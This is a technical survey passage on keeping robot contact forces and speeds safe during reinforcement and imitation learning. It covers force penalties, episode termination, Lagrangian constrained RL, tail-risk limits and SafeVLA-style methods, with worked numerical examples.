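The penalty did not slow the robot in either task. Without it, every attempt at a third task failed because the nut slipped out of the gripper. But the penalty did not keep force within the limit, since the average peak forces were above the highest limit used in training. A single limit for the whole attempt also works badly for some tasks. A snap-fit buckle needs 15 N to close, but that much force is safe only once the two halves line up. When the robot was allowed to press hard from the start, the buckle sometimes slipped in the gripper and only 6 of 10 attempts succeeded.

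### Too small and too large

A force penalty that is too small has almost no effect. With β = 0.001 in the plug example, the penalty for the 100 N knock equals the penalty for two milliseconds of delay, so almost any time saving outweighs it.

If the penalty is too large, doing nothing can score best. Suppose the insertion takes one second and requires a force 20 N above the limit for half of that time. With β = 0.1 it scores 500 − 50 − 50 = 400. With β = 2 it scores −550, which is worse than the −190 for hovering above the socket until a timeout at step 190. More training will not help in this case, because the designer has set the limit too low or β too high.

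As the previous section mentioned, a policy that meets the penalty before the reward may learn to avoid contact, and this can happen even when gentle contact would score higher. DeepMind researchers demonstrated this in 2019 with a five-fingered robot hand that had to press a block with more than 5 N. In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they penalised *impact*, which they defined as the increase in force m from one step to the next:

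penalty = m / (1 + e^(−2(m − 2)))

Going from 0 to 5 N in one step incurs a penalty of about 5, while the reward for success is only 1. Building up the same force in ten steps of 0.5 N, which takes half a second, incurs a total penalty of 0.24, so the net reward for a successful gentle press is clearly positive. In simulation, policies trained without the penalty soon learned to press the block, but hit it hard. Policies trained with the penalty never learned the task.

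A second version of the task used a fragile block that broke at an impact above 3 N. The penalty for breaking it was 0.5, and the reward for success was 5. Policies trained on these two terms alone still broke the block a few times and then stayed away from it, because they encountered the penalty before the reward.

The researchers rewarded the policy for curiosity about the penalty. Five small networks predicted how large the impact penalty would be, and the policy received a bonus where their predictions were poor. The bonus shrank as the penalty grew, which encouraged light touches over heavy blows. In simulation, these policies learned to press the ordinary block as fast as the unpenalised ones and with less impact. The method also did best on a real hand, over 25,000 training steps. The tasks were simple. The penalty also covers only increases in force, so a hard push incurs almost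 no penalty if it builds up slowly enough.

The avoidance problem persists in newer work. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that legged robots trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams tend to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. Penalties can also make a robot delay moving. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a walking robot received its task reward at the end of the attempt but received penalties throughout, with more while it walked. Because discounting gives later penalties less weight, the best strategy was to put off walking, so the researchers added a reward for moving towards the target.

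### Jerky commands

The λ term in the plug reward targets a different kind of roughness. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) explains that RL tends to exploit rapid changes in the command to earn more reward, which makes motion jittery and can make a policy fail when it moves from simulation to a real robot. The usual remedy for walking robots is to penalise the change between consecutive actions, but engineers have to tune the penalty's weight by hand. Smoother commands can also save energy. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues cut a real drone's power consumption by almost 80%.

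When the smoothness penalty is in the reward, the algorithm has to find smooth behaviour by trial and error. Mysore and colleagues instead put the penalty in the training *loss*, the quantity that the algorithm reduces when it adjusts the network. The algorithm can then calculate directly which adjustments would bring consecutive actions closer together. This also avoids a problem with penalties in the reward. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes from earlier work that they can increase jitter when task rewards are rare.

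Ahn and colleagues also tested when to apply the penalty. Their method, CATS, raises the penalty's weight steadily from zero until the end of training. On a simulated four-legged robot, one standard RL algorithm earned an average return of 3,656 without smoothing. Applying the full penalty from the start lowered that to 2,572, while ramping it up gave 4,251. Ramping also cut the jitter score to about a quarter of its unsmoothed value, though the constant penalty cut it further. Across five simulated tasks and two algorithms, CATS reduced the jitter score by 63% on average. The gradual increase probably helps because a policy needs to find rewarding behaviour before it can learn to refine it, which would also explain the robot hand's failures.

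A smooth policy can still apply too much force. An arm that presses on a connector with a constant 100 N needs no change in its commands, so it incurs no smoothness penalty. Pulling back sharply after an unexpected collision incurs a large penalty, so too much smoothing could suppress the movement that limits the damage.

### PAC-ACT, faster and gentler in simulation

Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-ACT*, avoid the problem of learning from nothing by starting with an imitation policy. In their main task, called Contour, a simulated arm moves a thin probe around the inside of a rubber ring and has to touch four regions. The ring's position varies by up to 2 cm. The starting policy uses ACT (Action Chunking Transformer), an imitation method that predicts long action chunks, and it learned from 800 demonstrations. RL then trains it further with a reward that contains

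- a bonus for the first touch of each region and another for reaching all four;
- penalties for unnecessary movement, abrupt actions and tilting the probe;
- a penalty for time;
- a penalty when the contact force leaves the safe range, whose upper limit is 60 N.

Pang and colleagues do not publish the weights of these penalties, so nobody can work out how many seconds are penalised as much as one newton of force. They do give a weight of 2 for one further penalty, which applies to the squared difference between the new policy's actions and those of the original. This keeps the new policy close to movements that already work.

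RL raised the success rate from 60% to 100% over 50 test attempts and cut the average duration from 48.5 to 17.1 seconds. The average before RL includes failures, most of which ran until the 60-second timeout. If all of them did, the successful attempts took about 41 seconds, so the policy still became much faster at the task itself. Videos show the policy speeding up between contacts and slowing down near corners and contact points. This pattern is desirable, but Pang and colleagues report it only as an observation, without measurements.

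They also compared the forces with those of two other imitation policies: Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by removing noise step by step, and the VLA π0.5.

| | ACT | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 | PAC-ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 60% | 60% | 79% | 100% |
| Median peak force | 105.4 N | 6.76 N | 8.35 N | 20.74 N |
| Highest force | 8,452.5 N | 3,144.6 N | 7,349.0 N | 120.9 N |
| Force readings above 60 N | 4.6% | 2.0% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
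| Attempts with a reading above 60 N | 20% | 56% | 88% | 6% |

Some of these numbers contradict each other. A median peak of 105.4 N means that at least half of the ACT attempts reached 105.4 N or more, but the table lists only 20% as exceeding 60 N. The other two imitation policies have reported median peaks of 6.76 and 8.35 N, so at most half of their attempts can have exceeded 60 N, yet the table lists 56% and 88%. Only the PAC-ACT column is consistent. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the fivefold drop in median peak force is weak evidence.

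The share of readings above 60 N fell from 4.6% to 0.1%, and the highest force also fell. Neither result depends on the median. The highest forces come from rare collisions, such as ACT driving the probe into the table, and are probably due in large part to the simulator's rigid surfaces. The force test also stopped every attempt after 30 seconds. ACT needed longer than that on average, so the test often did not cover the end of its task.

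It is also unclear how much the force penalty contributed, because Pang and colleagues did not train a version that lacked only this term. A version trained with the success bonus alone still reached 100% success when another loss term limited how far each update could change the policy. Without that loss term, the policy took a shortcut and touched several boundaries directly, and its success rate reached 88.5% before falling to 72.7%. They report no forces for either version. Better aim could account for part of the improvement, since a probe that goes to the right place has fewer accidental collisions. Force readings are used only in the reward, so the policy runs without a force sensor and has to prevent hard contact using cameras and joint angles.

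### Ending the attempt

A designer can end the attempt as soon as the force crosses a limit, instead of penalising each newton. The policy then loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. If the expected future reward at that moment is V, ending the attempt works like a penalty of V.

This penalty changes during training. With a reward of 1 for success, a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 steps left to finish, V is 0.61 if the robot would always succeed from there, but only 0.03 if it would succeed 5% of the time. In the second case, ending the attempt loses almost no expected reward. Termination is therefore a weak deterrent early in training, when the policy performs worst, and becomes stronger as the policy improves.

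*DeepMimic* (2018), which trained animated characters to copy human motion, ended an attempt when the torso or head touched the ground. The character earned no reward for the remaining time. Ending the attempt early also improved the training data, which would otherwise have consisted largely of characters struggling on the floor.

With a pure step penalty, V is negative, so ending the attempt early improves the score, as it did for the dropped plug in the previous section. If exceeding a force limit ends the attempt, hitting something may be the quickest way to end it.

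A terminal penalty corrects this only if it is large enough. In Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues' *ROSARL* (2023), a small example has a goal two steps away and an unsafe state one step away. Each ordinary step costs 1. If entering the unsafe state also costs only 1, the best policy goes straight there, and it chooses the goal only if the penalty exceeds 2. More generally, they prove that the reward for ending in an unsafe state has to be lower than

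(R_min − R_max) · D / C

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a step. D is the largest number of steps an attempt can be expected to last, and C, between 0 and 1, measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of a safe ending. For a plug task with rewards between −1 and 0, D = 190 and C = 1, the penalty must exceed 190. If the choice of policy changes that chance by only ten percentage points (C = 0.1), the penalty must exceed 1,900.

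With a penalty that large, the best policy has the lowest achievable chance of an unsafe ending, whatever the other rewards are. But finding that policy can take longer. In a grid world with lava, larger penalties slowed learning, while small ones produced unsafe policies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) addresses how a discount factor affects the penalty needed. If damage becomes unavoidable some steps before it happens, the penalty must be large enough to deter the earlier mistake even after discounting.

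A fixed limit also ignores the size of a violation. With a limit of 60 N, a force of 61 N ends the attempt just as 600 N does, while 59 N incurs no penalty. The policy also gets no practice at recovering from a mistake that ends the attempt. *Light-Loco-Parkour* softens the rule for this reason. A contact force above 1 N on the torso still ends the attempt at once, but a robot that tips too far has only a 1% chance of termination at each step, which gives it about 100 steps on average to regain its balance. Constraints as Terminations, a method in the next section, builds on the same idea of ending attempts at random.

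### KinetIQ Ascend, a force stop on real robots

*KinetIQ Ascend*, published by the robot maker Humanoid in June 2026, uses termination instead of a force penalty. It trains VLAs by RL on real two-armed robots that work around the clock. The reward is a bonus for success, minus small penalties for errors that are easy to detect, such as a failed grasp. It has no term for speed, because discounting already favours faster success. Without a step penalty, the expected future reward is normally positive, so the policy loses reward when an attempt ends early. The starting policies also succeeded often enough for this loss to be significant.

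The robot's compliant arms are its first protection, but an arm at the end of a joint's range cannot yield any further, and the force passes into its structure. Humanoid therefore added a sensor check at the wrist. When the measured load crosses a threshold, the robot stops and replays its most recent commands in reverse, which pulls the arm back the way it came, and the attempt ends. Retreating helps because, as the first section described, an arm that only stops on contact may keep pressing.

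Discounting alone did not produce the full increase in speed, because the random variation in RL explores only small changes to a movement and rarely discovers a much faster one. Humanoid therefore also played back the policy's commands at a higher rate. In one run, the policy earned an average reward of about 0.8 at its normal 60 commands per second. At 75, the reward dropped to about 0.4, and training continued until it recovered. Humanoid then raised the rate to 90, where the reward again fell and recovered. The rate has to rise in small steps because the original policy performed too badly at 90 for RL to recover reliably.

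The drops happen because gripper fingers have a maximum closing speed. At a higher playback rate, the arm starts to pull away before the fingers have a firm hold. RL has to relearn the timing at each speed.

Humanoid tested the method on three tasks. The robot picked steel bearing rings from a bin and placed them on a conveyor, handed bottles to a person, and lifted totes (open storage boxes) with both arms.

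| Task | Robot time for RL | Throughput | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing rings | 5 days | 291 to 412 an hour | 60% to 67% of grasps | 27.2 to 19.5 s per cycle |
| Bottle handover | 3 days | up 85% | 80% to 98% | down 35% |
| Totes | 4 days | 122 to 279 an hour | 77.6% to 98.9% | 22.9 to 12.8 s |

More of the gain came from speed than from reliability. For the totes, shorter attempts multiplied throughput by 1.79, and the higher success rate multiplied it by 1.27. Together, these two factors account for the whole increase.

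These are the company's own figures, but its method of comparison is sound. During training, Humanoid ran the original policy in about 10% of attempts so that it could separate the effects of learning from those of changes in the surroundings. In one run the reward rose from 0.6 to 0.75, but the original policy's reward rose just as much, so the gain did not come from RL.

There is much less evidence on safety. Humanoid reports that the force stop triggered less and less often during training, but gives neither the numbers nor the threshold. It also publishes no contact forces or count of damaged parts, even though it describes collisions and large forces as routine in its work. Fewer stops could mean gentler contact, or contact that stays just below the threshold. Unless the policy has learned to slow down before contact, an arm moving 1.5 times as fast as before would hit an object with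 1.5 times the peak force and 2.25 times the energy, according to the spring formula.

In the ring task, Humanoid applied RL only to picking up the rings, because that was the hard part. The policy also carried them to the conveyor at the higher speed, though it had not practised that stage under the force stop. Throughput rose as hoped, but any reduction in force the policy learned while picking may not carry over to the transfer.

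## Setting a damage budget instead of a penalty weight

With a penalty weight, the designer sets how much extra time the robot should take to reduce force by one newton, but learns how hard the robot presses only after training. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a limit on excess force, and the training algorithm searches for the weight that keeps the policy within that limit.

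The usual framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, adopted from work of the 1990s. Besides a reward r, each step has a cost c, such as the number of newtons above a force limit. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

E stands for the average over attempts, and d is the constraint budget. A robot can have several costs, each with its own budget.

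The discount factor applies to the cost as well. With γ = 0.99, an impact at step 95, when the plug reaches the socket, counts 0.38 times as much as an impact at the start. An engineer who wants at most one such impact in ten attempts therefore has to set d to 0.038, not 0.1.

### A weight that adjusts itself

Most methods fold the constraint into the objective with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

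For any fixed λ, this is ordinary RL with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. But after each batch of attempts, the algorithm also updates λ, with a step size α:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

The weight rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls otherwise. It stops at zero because a negative weight would reward damage.

*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains VLAs inside a learned video simulator, uses d = 0.2 and α = 0.05. Its cost, between 0 and 1, estimates how likely the arm is to touch an obstacle. Suppose λ starts at 0 and three batches have average costs of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1.

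| Update | Average cost | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.05 × 0.4 = +0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 × 0.3 = +0.015 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 × (−0.1) = −0.005 | 0.030 |

SafeDojo rescales reward and cost to the same spread, so at this point the cost has 3% of the task reward's weight. If the cost stayed at 0.6, λ would take 50 updates to reach 1.

Once training settles, λ is roughly how much more reward the robot would get if the damage budget were one unit larger. With a reward of −1 per step, a final λ of 5 means that raising the budget by one unit would save about five steps. If λ ends at 0, the budget isn't slowing the robot down.

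A fixed weight equal to the final λ could in principle produce much the same policy, so the main advantage of a budget is that nobody has to find that weight by hand. The range of workable weights can be narrow. On a simulated four-legged robot, Achiam and colleagues found that a fixed weight of 1 led to massive safety costs, while a weight of 5 kept the policy from learning to earn any reward. *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) reports both failures with collision penalties on a simulated arm. Two penalties in between earned similar rewards, but one led to twice as many collisions as the other.

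### Oscillation and violations during training

The multiplier λ reacts to costs that have already occurred. When the cost comes down to d, λ is at its peak, so the policy keeps getting more cautious and the cost drops well below the budget. λ then falls for many batches, the policy becomes less cautious, and the cost rises above the budget again. A smaller α reduces these swings but keeps the cost over budget for longer.

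Achiam and colleagues often saw such over- and under-correction. In one task, the four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, around iteration 350. The cost then rose faster than the multiplier could increase. Starting λ at 1,000 kept a simpler simulated robot within its limits but could substantially reduce its reward.

The method therefore aims to meet the budget only at the end of training. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on a real robot, breaking a connector in the first hour does as much damage as breaking it later.

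Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) was an early answer to this problem. It recalculates the multiplier from scratch at every update and restricts how far an update may change the policy, so that each new policy should approximately meet the budget. In simulated running and collecting tasks, the cost stayed close to the limit. The proven guarantee is much looser, because it lets the cost exceed d by up to

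√(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits the change in the policy, and ε is the largest amount by which the new policy's choice of action raises or lowers the expected cost in any one state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is 1,400 times ε. CPO also becomes slow when a robot has many constraints. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) found that optimisation time grew in proportion to the number of constraints, and they used a different algorithm for their walking robots.

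### Averages, steps and worst cases

A policy can stay within its budget and still cause rare, severe impacts. Suppose the cost of an attempt is the number of newtons by which peak force exceeds 60 N, and the budget d is 1, ignoring discounting. A policy that peaks at 61 N every time meets this budget exactly. So does a policy that stays below 60 N in 199 attempts out of 200 and hits the socket with a peak force of 260 N in the other.

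A per-step limit, which restricts how often the force exceeds 60 N, is worse here because it favors the policy with the 260 N collision. That policy exceeds 60 N for only a step or two in 200 attempts, while the 61 N policy exceeds it in every attempt. Per-step limits suit cases where all violations are equally bad, such as touching a stove.

A *tail-risk* constraint applies only to the worst attempts. The common measure is *conditional value at risk*, which here is the average excess force over a chosen fraction of the worst attempts, such as the worst 1%. This average is 1 N for the 61 N policy. It is 100 N for the other policy, because half of its worst 1% are collisions with an excess of 200 N. Only the first policy meets a tail budget of 5 N. A tail-risk constraint needs far more data, though, since the worst 1% of 300 attempts is three attempts.

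Achiam and colleagues cite a 2015 Lagrangian method for percentile limits, and Zhang and colleagues mention risk-aware limits as a way to reduce rare but damaging force spikes. The robot experiments below use neither. *SafeDojo* comes nearest. It averages the cost over the 16 riskiest steps of an attempt, so that hundreds of harmless steps don't dilute the effect of a short collision. But the budget applies to the average of this cost across attempts. The budget of 0.2 is also fairly generous. An attempt with three steps of certain contact and no risk at any other step has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the budget.

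Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, use the worst moment instead of a sum. They define a safety margin ℓ, which is negative when the robot breaks a limit (for a force limit, it could be 60 N minus the current force), and train a network to estimate

V(s) = max over π, min over t: γᵗ ℓ(sₜ)

If V is negative, every available policy will eventually break the limit from state s. Training rewards only task progress where the network estimates that the policy's action is safe, and elsewhere it rewards only a return to safety. This removes the constant trade-off between reward and cost in safe states. The method still uses a multiplier with a cost budget, but it affects only the states that the network flags as unsafe.

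### Walking robots with torque and speed limits

Some of the best evidence from real machines comes from walking robots, whose motors and joints have published limits. Kim and colleagues trained controllers in simulation for six four-legged robots and one humanoid, weighing between 11 and 135 kg. They kept only three reward terms, for following the commanded velocity, saving torque and moving smoothly. They handled the other requirements with eleven constraints, including ones on joint torque, joint speed and contact between the ground and anything but the feet. The limit on violations was 2.5% of steps for contact, and 2.5% of joint values, counting every joint at every step, for torque and speed.

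They replaced the multiplier with a term log(d − J_C)/t for each constraint, where J_C is the cost, d is its budget and t = 100. The slope of this term acts as a weight of 1/(t(d − J_C)) on the cost, which grows as the cost approaches the budget. With γ = 0.99, a 2.5% limit becomes a budget of 2.5, so the weight is 0.01 at a cost of 1.5, 0.1 at 2.4 and 1 at 2.49. The weight therefore increases before the policy reaches the limit, whereas a multiplier starts rising only after the policy has exceeded it.

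All seven simulated robots met their limits. Kim and colleagues then recorded about 25 minutes of outdoor walking with a real four-legged robot, Raibo. Its violation rates were 0.1% for joint speed and 0.2% for torque, far below 2.5%. The recordings show that the limits carried over from simulation, but Kim and colleagues give no real-world violation rate for a robot trained on rewards alone, so the recordings don't show how much the constraints improved on ordinary training.

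In simulation, Raibo followed velocity commands less accurately with the constrained policy than with one trained on twelve carefully tuned reward terms, with an error of 0.498 against 0.359. Most of that gap came from the shape of the tracking reward, since the constrained policy's error was 0.367, at a similar torque, when both policies used the same shape. On a robot twice as heavy, the tuned rewards worked poorly, while the constrained version still walked well without retuning.

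*Constraints as Terminations* applies the random termination that the previous section mentioned. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with limits of 3 newton-metres on joint torque, 16 radians per second on joint speed and 50 N on the force at each foot. When the robot breaks a limit, the algorithm scales down all future reward by 1 − δ, where

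δ = p_max · min(1, violation / largest recent violation)

and takes the highest δ if the robot breaks several limits at once. Suppose a joint applies 3.6 newton-metres, 0.6 too much, and the largest recent excess was 1.2. With p_max = 0.25, δ is 0.125, so the policy loses an eighth of its future reward. As training reduces the largest violation to 0.6, the same excess comes to cost a quarter. The simulated robot keeps walking after a violation, which gives it practice at recovering.

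On flat ground in simulation, the policy exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time and earned a reward of 683. The baseline, N-P3O, exceeded the limit 8% of the time and earned 593. N-P3O is a constrained method that adds a penalty to the training loss only while the cost is over budget. Chane-Sane and colleagues had to reimplement it and turn two of its constraints into rewards to get it to train. When they made every limit in their own method strict, so that any violation could remove all future reward, the robot learned nothing, because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit.

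The real robot then attempted stairs, a slope and a 24 cm platform, 40 times each. It succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A version that also expressed the velocity command as a constraint succeeded in 91% of attempts but exceeded the limit 1.7% of the time. Most of the difference came from walking up stairs sideways, which the first version often did not attempt. The evaluation covers torque but not foot force, so it doesn't show how hard the robot hit the ground.

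*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) takes constrained training to Bolt, a two-legged robot that balances on point feet.

### SafeVLA and its successors

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the Lagrangian method to VLAs. Their simulated robot moves through houses to find objects, pick them up or fetch them from another room. Each violation has a cost of 1. The robot commits a violation when it keeps bumping into a corner, hits something it saw earlier, disturbs fragile objects, knocks down something balanced on an edge or touches dangerous equipment. They compared their method with FLaRe, which uses RL to improve task success alone, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts the costs from the reward. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of violations per attempt.

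| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82%, 12.4 | 75%, 4.8 | 87%, 1.9 |
| Pick it up | 91%, 7.1 | 92%, 7.5 | 93%, 0.4 |
| Fetch it | 61%, 43.4 | 45%, 18.2 | 64%, 8.1 |

Total violations across the three tasks were 84% lower than with FLaRe. In a separate test of several fixed penalty weights, no weight that met the budget matched the adaptive multiplier's success rate.

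Success rates were probably higher because collisions also make the task fail. FLaRe's costs were higher in failed attempts, with a correlation of −0.39 between cost and success. A constraint can't add better policies to those already available, but training that avoids collisions may also steer the search towards policies that work.

*SafeVLA* also reports progress on rare, severe cases, with no attempt having a cost above 10 and the highest cost at 1/35 of FLaRe's. This result almost certainly excludes fetching, where the average cost was 8.1 and some attempts would therefore be likely to exceed 10. On tasks deliberately made impossible, the policy averaged 2.2 violations, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe, so its violations stayed low even when it could not succeed.

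The constraint worked much less well without suitable training scenes. When *SafeVLA* trained the policy in single rooms without the designed hazards, the same algorithm produced 5.0 violations per attempt instead of 1.9, and success fell to 65%. The budget for finding an object was about 2.3 violations, but the average rose modestly, to between 2.5 and 3.2, when colours, lighting or materials were altered, so the policy met its budget only under familiar conditions. *SafeVLA* also ran the pick-up policy on a real two-armed robot, but provides only videos of it, without violation rates.

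Two methods from 2026 compare themselves with SafeVLA directly:

- *SafeDojo* lets the policy practise in predicted video, so that exploration breaks nothing. On a simulated Franka arm with obstacles near the target, it raised the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision by 8.25 percentage points over the best of six baselines. With obstacles in new places it was only competitive with the best baseline that trains without a world model. It also had the best average on five tasks with a real arm.
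- Tayal and Nambi report 57% lower cumulative cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 13 percentage points higher, averaged over five environments. These range from a simple car to a Franka arm that reaches across a table. A vision-language model judges safety from images, so the method needs no cost label for each step, but it also inherits that model's mistakes.

None of these VLA experiments sets a budget in newtons. They count or predict collisions, so a light brush against a cupboard can count as much as a blow that dents it. A collision count is also of little use for insertion tasks, because a plug has to touch its socket.

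A low cost can also mean that the robot stopped before finishing its task. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes three attempts to find an apple in SafeVLA's test environment. The original policy failed with a cost of 23, and a method that checks only the next few actions for safety stopped early with a cost of 3. The paper's own method, which re-ranks a policy's proposed actions without retraining it, reached the apple with a cost of 11. Across six settings, it lowered the average cost by 2% to 58%, while the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's.

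*VLSA* (2025) objects to the whole approach because safety is a soft objective during training and nothing enforces the limit while the robot runs. This describes SafeVLA fairly and is the reason to add a safety filter, which a later section covers.

### Who chooses the budget

A damage budget can be as arbitrary as a penalty weight, since someone still has to choose d. *SafeVLA* sets each budget at 20% of the cost that FLaRe reaches after training. This common practice avoids picking an absolute number, but it gives the new policy a larger budget when the baseline is less safe. For fetching, 20% of FLaRe's test cost is almost nine violations per attempt, which is too many for a robot at home. Halving the budget to 10% is possible, though it slightly reduced success in the object-finding task.

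People can argue about a physical limit using evidence from outside the training run. A motor's data sheet gives its maximum torque, a connector's maker can test how much force the pins survive, and ISO/TS 15066 lists what a hand tolerates. Kim and colleagues read the torque and speed limits automatically from each robot's description file. A penalty weight of 0.1 per newton has no such source, and its effect changes whenever another reward term changes.

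They also compared the two approaches in a small example, using a simulated robot that touched the ground with the wrong parts of its body, slipped and used the wrong gait. Fixing these faults with rewards took nine rounds of tuning. The weight on body contact had to rise from 1 to 10,000 before the contact stopped, and a weight of 10,000 on slipping then reduced the robot's speed. Fixing them with constraints took three additions, one for each fault, and the first value worked each time. The method's inventors ran this comparison and knew which limits to set, so it probably overstates how much tuning a newcomer would avoid.

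However, a designer who sets a limit in newtons also has to decide how often the robot may exceed it, and no data sheet lists that number. Kim and colleagues' 2.5% is less strict than it sounds, because their controller runs at 100 steps a second and would therefore be permitted an average of 2.5 steps of body contact every second. They chose a small value above zero because a policy that acts partly at random can hardly meet a limit of zero.

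A factory might prefer to state the budget in damage, for example one broken connector in 10,000 insertions. That number is easy to justify but almost useless for training. In a batch of 300 attempts at that rate, there is a 97% chance that nothing breaks, so λ falls. If one connector does break, the measured rate is 33 times the budget and λ jumps. The budget therefore has to apply to something that happens often enough to measure, such as force above a limit, with the limit set well below the force that breaks the part.

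## What demonstrations teach a robot about speed and force

Imitation learning has no reward to penalise and no damage budget to set. Unless engineers add a limit elsewhere, the robot's speed and force come from the demonstrations. Behaviour cloning adjusts the policy π to minimise the average of

‖π(o) − a‖²

over all recorded pairs of an observation o and the action a that followed it. The formula contains neither time nor force, but time enters through the recording rate. If a log holds 20 target positions a second and neighbouring targets lie 5 mm apart, a policy that reproduces them moves at 0.1 m/s. Force carries over only if the recorded action produces the same push when the robot repeats it.

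### Commanded and reached positions

Many demonstrations come from *teleoperation*, in which a person moves a controller or a small "leader" arm and the robot follows. The log can then hold two positions for every moment: the one the operator commanded and the one the robot reached. In free air they differ mainly by the robot's lag. Against a stiff surface the robot stops, while the operator keeps moving the command to a point behind the surface. The arm's position controller acts roughly like a spring of stiffness K between the two:

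F ≈ K · (commanded position − reached position)

With a stiffness of K = 1,000 N/m, the robot pushes on a surface with 10 N when its commanded position is 10 mm behind that surface. A policy trained on commanded positions reproduces this gap, but one trained on the positions the robot reached commands the surface itself, so the robot touches it without pushing.

Xu, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Mind the Gap* (2026), using low-cost arms whose policies received camera images and positions but no force readings. One task included pressing a stiff microwave button, which takes about 10 N. They trained three versions of the VLA π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, and ran each version 20 times per task.

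| Policy learns to predict | Policy receives | Button | Plug, holes visible | Plug, holes hidden | Wiping a surface clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached positions | Reached positions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Commands | Reached positions | 18 | 19 | 8 | 4 |
| Commands | Both | 20 | 19 | 16 | 18 |

The policy trained on reached positions followed the right path to the button and froze there. With a smaller network, Diffusion Policy, the button results were 0, 14 and 20. Reached positions also leave out grip force. An operator holds a plug firmly by commanding the gripper to close to less than the plug's width, but the gripper stops at the plug's width. The policy that copied this reached width barely clamped the plug, which slipped during insertion.

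Giving the policy both signals helps because the gap between them works as a crude force sensor. When Xu and colleagues pressed the arm against a digital scale, the gap predicted the force closely (R² above 0.95). With this information, the policy could better distinguish hitting the faceplate from sliding into the hole. The policy trained without it often pushed hard while the plug was still misaligned and jammed it against the faceplate.

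However, the same gap does not always produce the same force, because the arm's effective stiffness varies with its pose. Between two poses, it changed by 60% sideways and 81% vertically. An error in position also changes the gap. If a policy repeats a command that lay 10 mm behind the surface, but the surface is now 5 mm closer, the push grows from 10 to 15 N at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m. The arm in the first section's example presses with 50 N per millimetre, so the same error would add 250 N. Xu and colleagues scored the tasks on success, so their results are strong evidence that copying commands fixes the problem of too little force, but they don't show how often it causes too much.

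Some ways of demonstrating produce no command. In *kinesthetic teaching*, a person pushes the robot's arm or fingers through the task, and *KineDex* (2025) points out that the recorded fingertip positions stay the same however hard the person presses. *DexForce* (2025) instead measures the contact force and calculates a target position behind the surface that would produce it. Policies trained on these targets averaged 76% success over six tasks, while policies trained without accounting for force almost never succeeded. Handheld grippers, used to record demonstrations without a robot, also log only where the gripper went.

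### How closely a policy copies the operator's pace

Robomimic, a public set of demonstrations for simulated tasks, labels its operators by experience, so researchers can check whether a policy learns the slow pace of its demonstrators. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) used it to train policies on either experienced or inexperienced operators. In a task where the robot places a square nut on a rod, inexperienced operators took 1.93 times as long per demonstration as experienced ones. Counting only successes that needed a single grasp, policies trained on inexperienced operators took 1.95 times as long from grasp to finish as those trained on experienced operators. The same ratio in the demonstrations was 1.74.

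With a limit of 25 seconds, policies trained on 100 demonstrations from inexperienced operators succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 55% for policies trained on the same number from experienced operators. With a limit of 100 seconds, the rates were 52% and 57%. Much of the gap at 25 seconds was therefore due to policies running out of time. In a second task, moving a can between bins, most of the gap remained even with the longer limit.

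More demonstrations do not necessarily make a policy reliable at high speed. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) trained a policy for a robot hand on demonstrations at a range of speeds. At normal speed, the success rate rose from 27% with 50 demonstrations to 100% with 297. At twice that speed, the fastest demonstrated, the success rate showed no such link to the number of demonstrations.

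### Which demonstrations to keep

Teams usually throw away failed demonstrations, which discards the evidence about which way of doing the task is risky. Suppose operators insert a plug 100 times quickly and 100 times slowly, and the quick way fails 20 times while the slow way never does. The cleaned dataset holds 80 quick and 100 slow insertions, all marked as successes. A policy that copies this mixture goes fast in 44% of its attempts. If its fast attempts fail as often as the operators' did, it fails in about 9% of all attempts. RECAP preserves the evidence of risk by keeping failures and labelling them.

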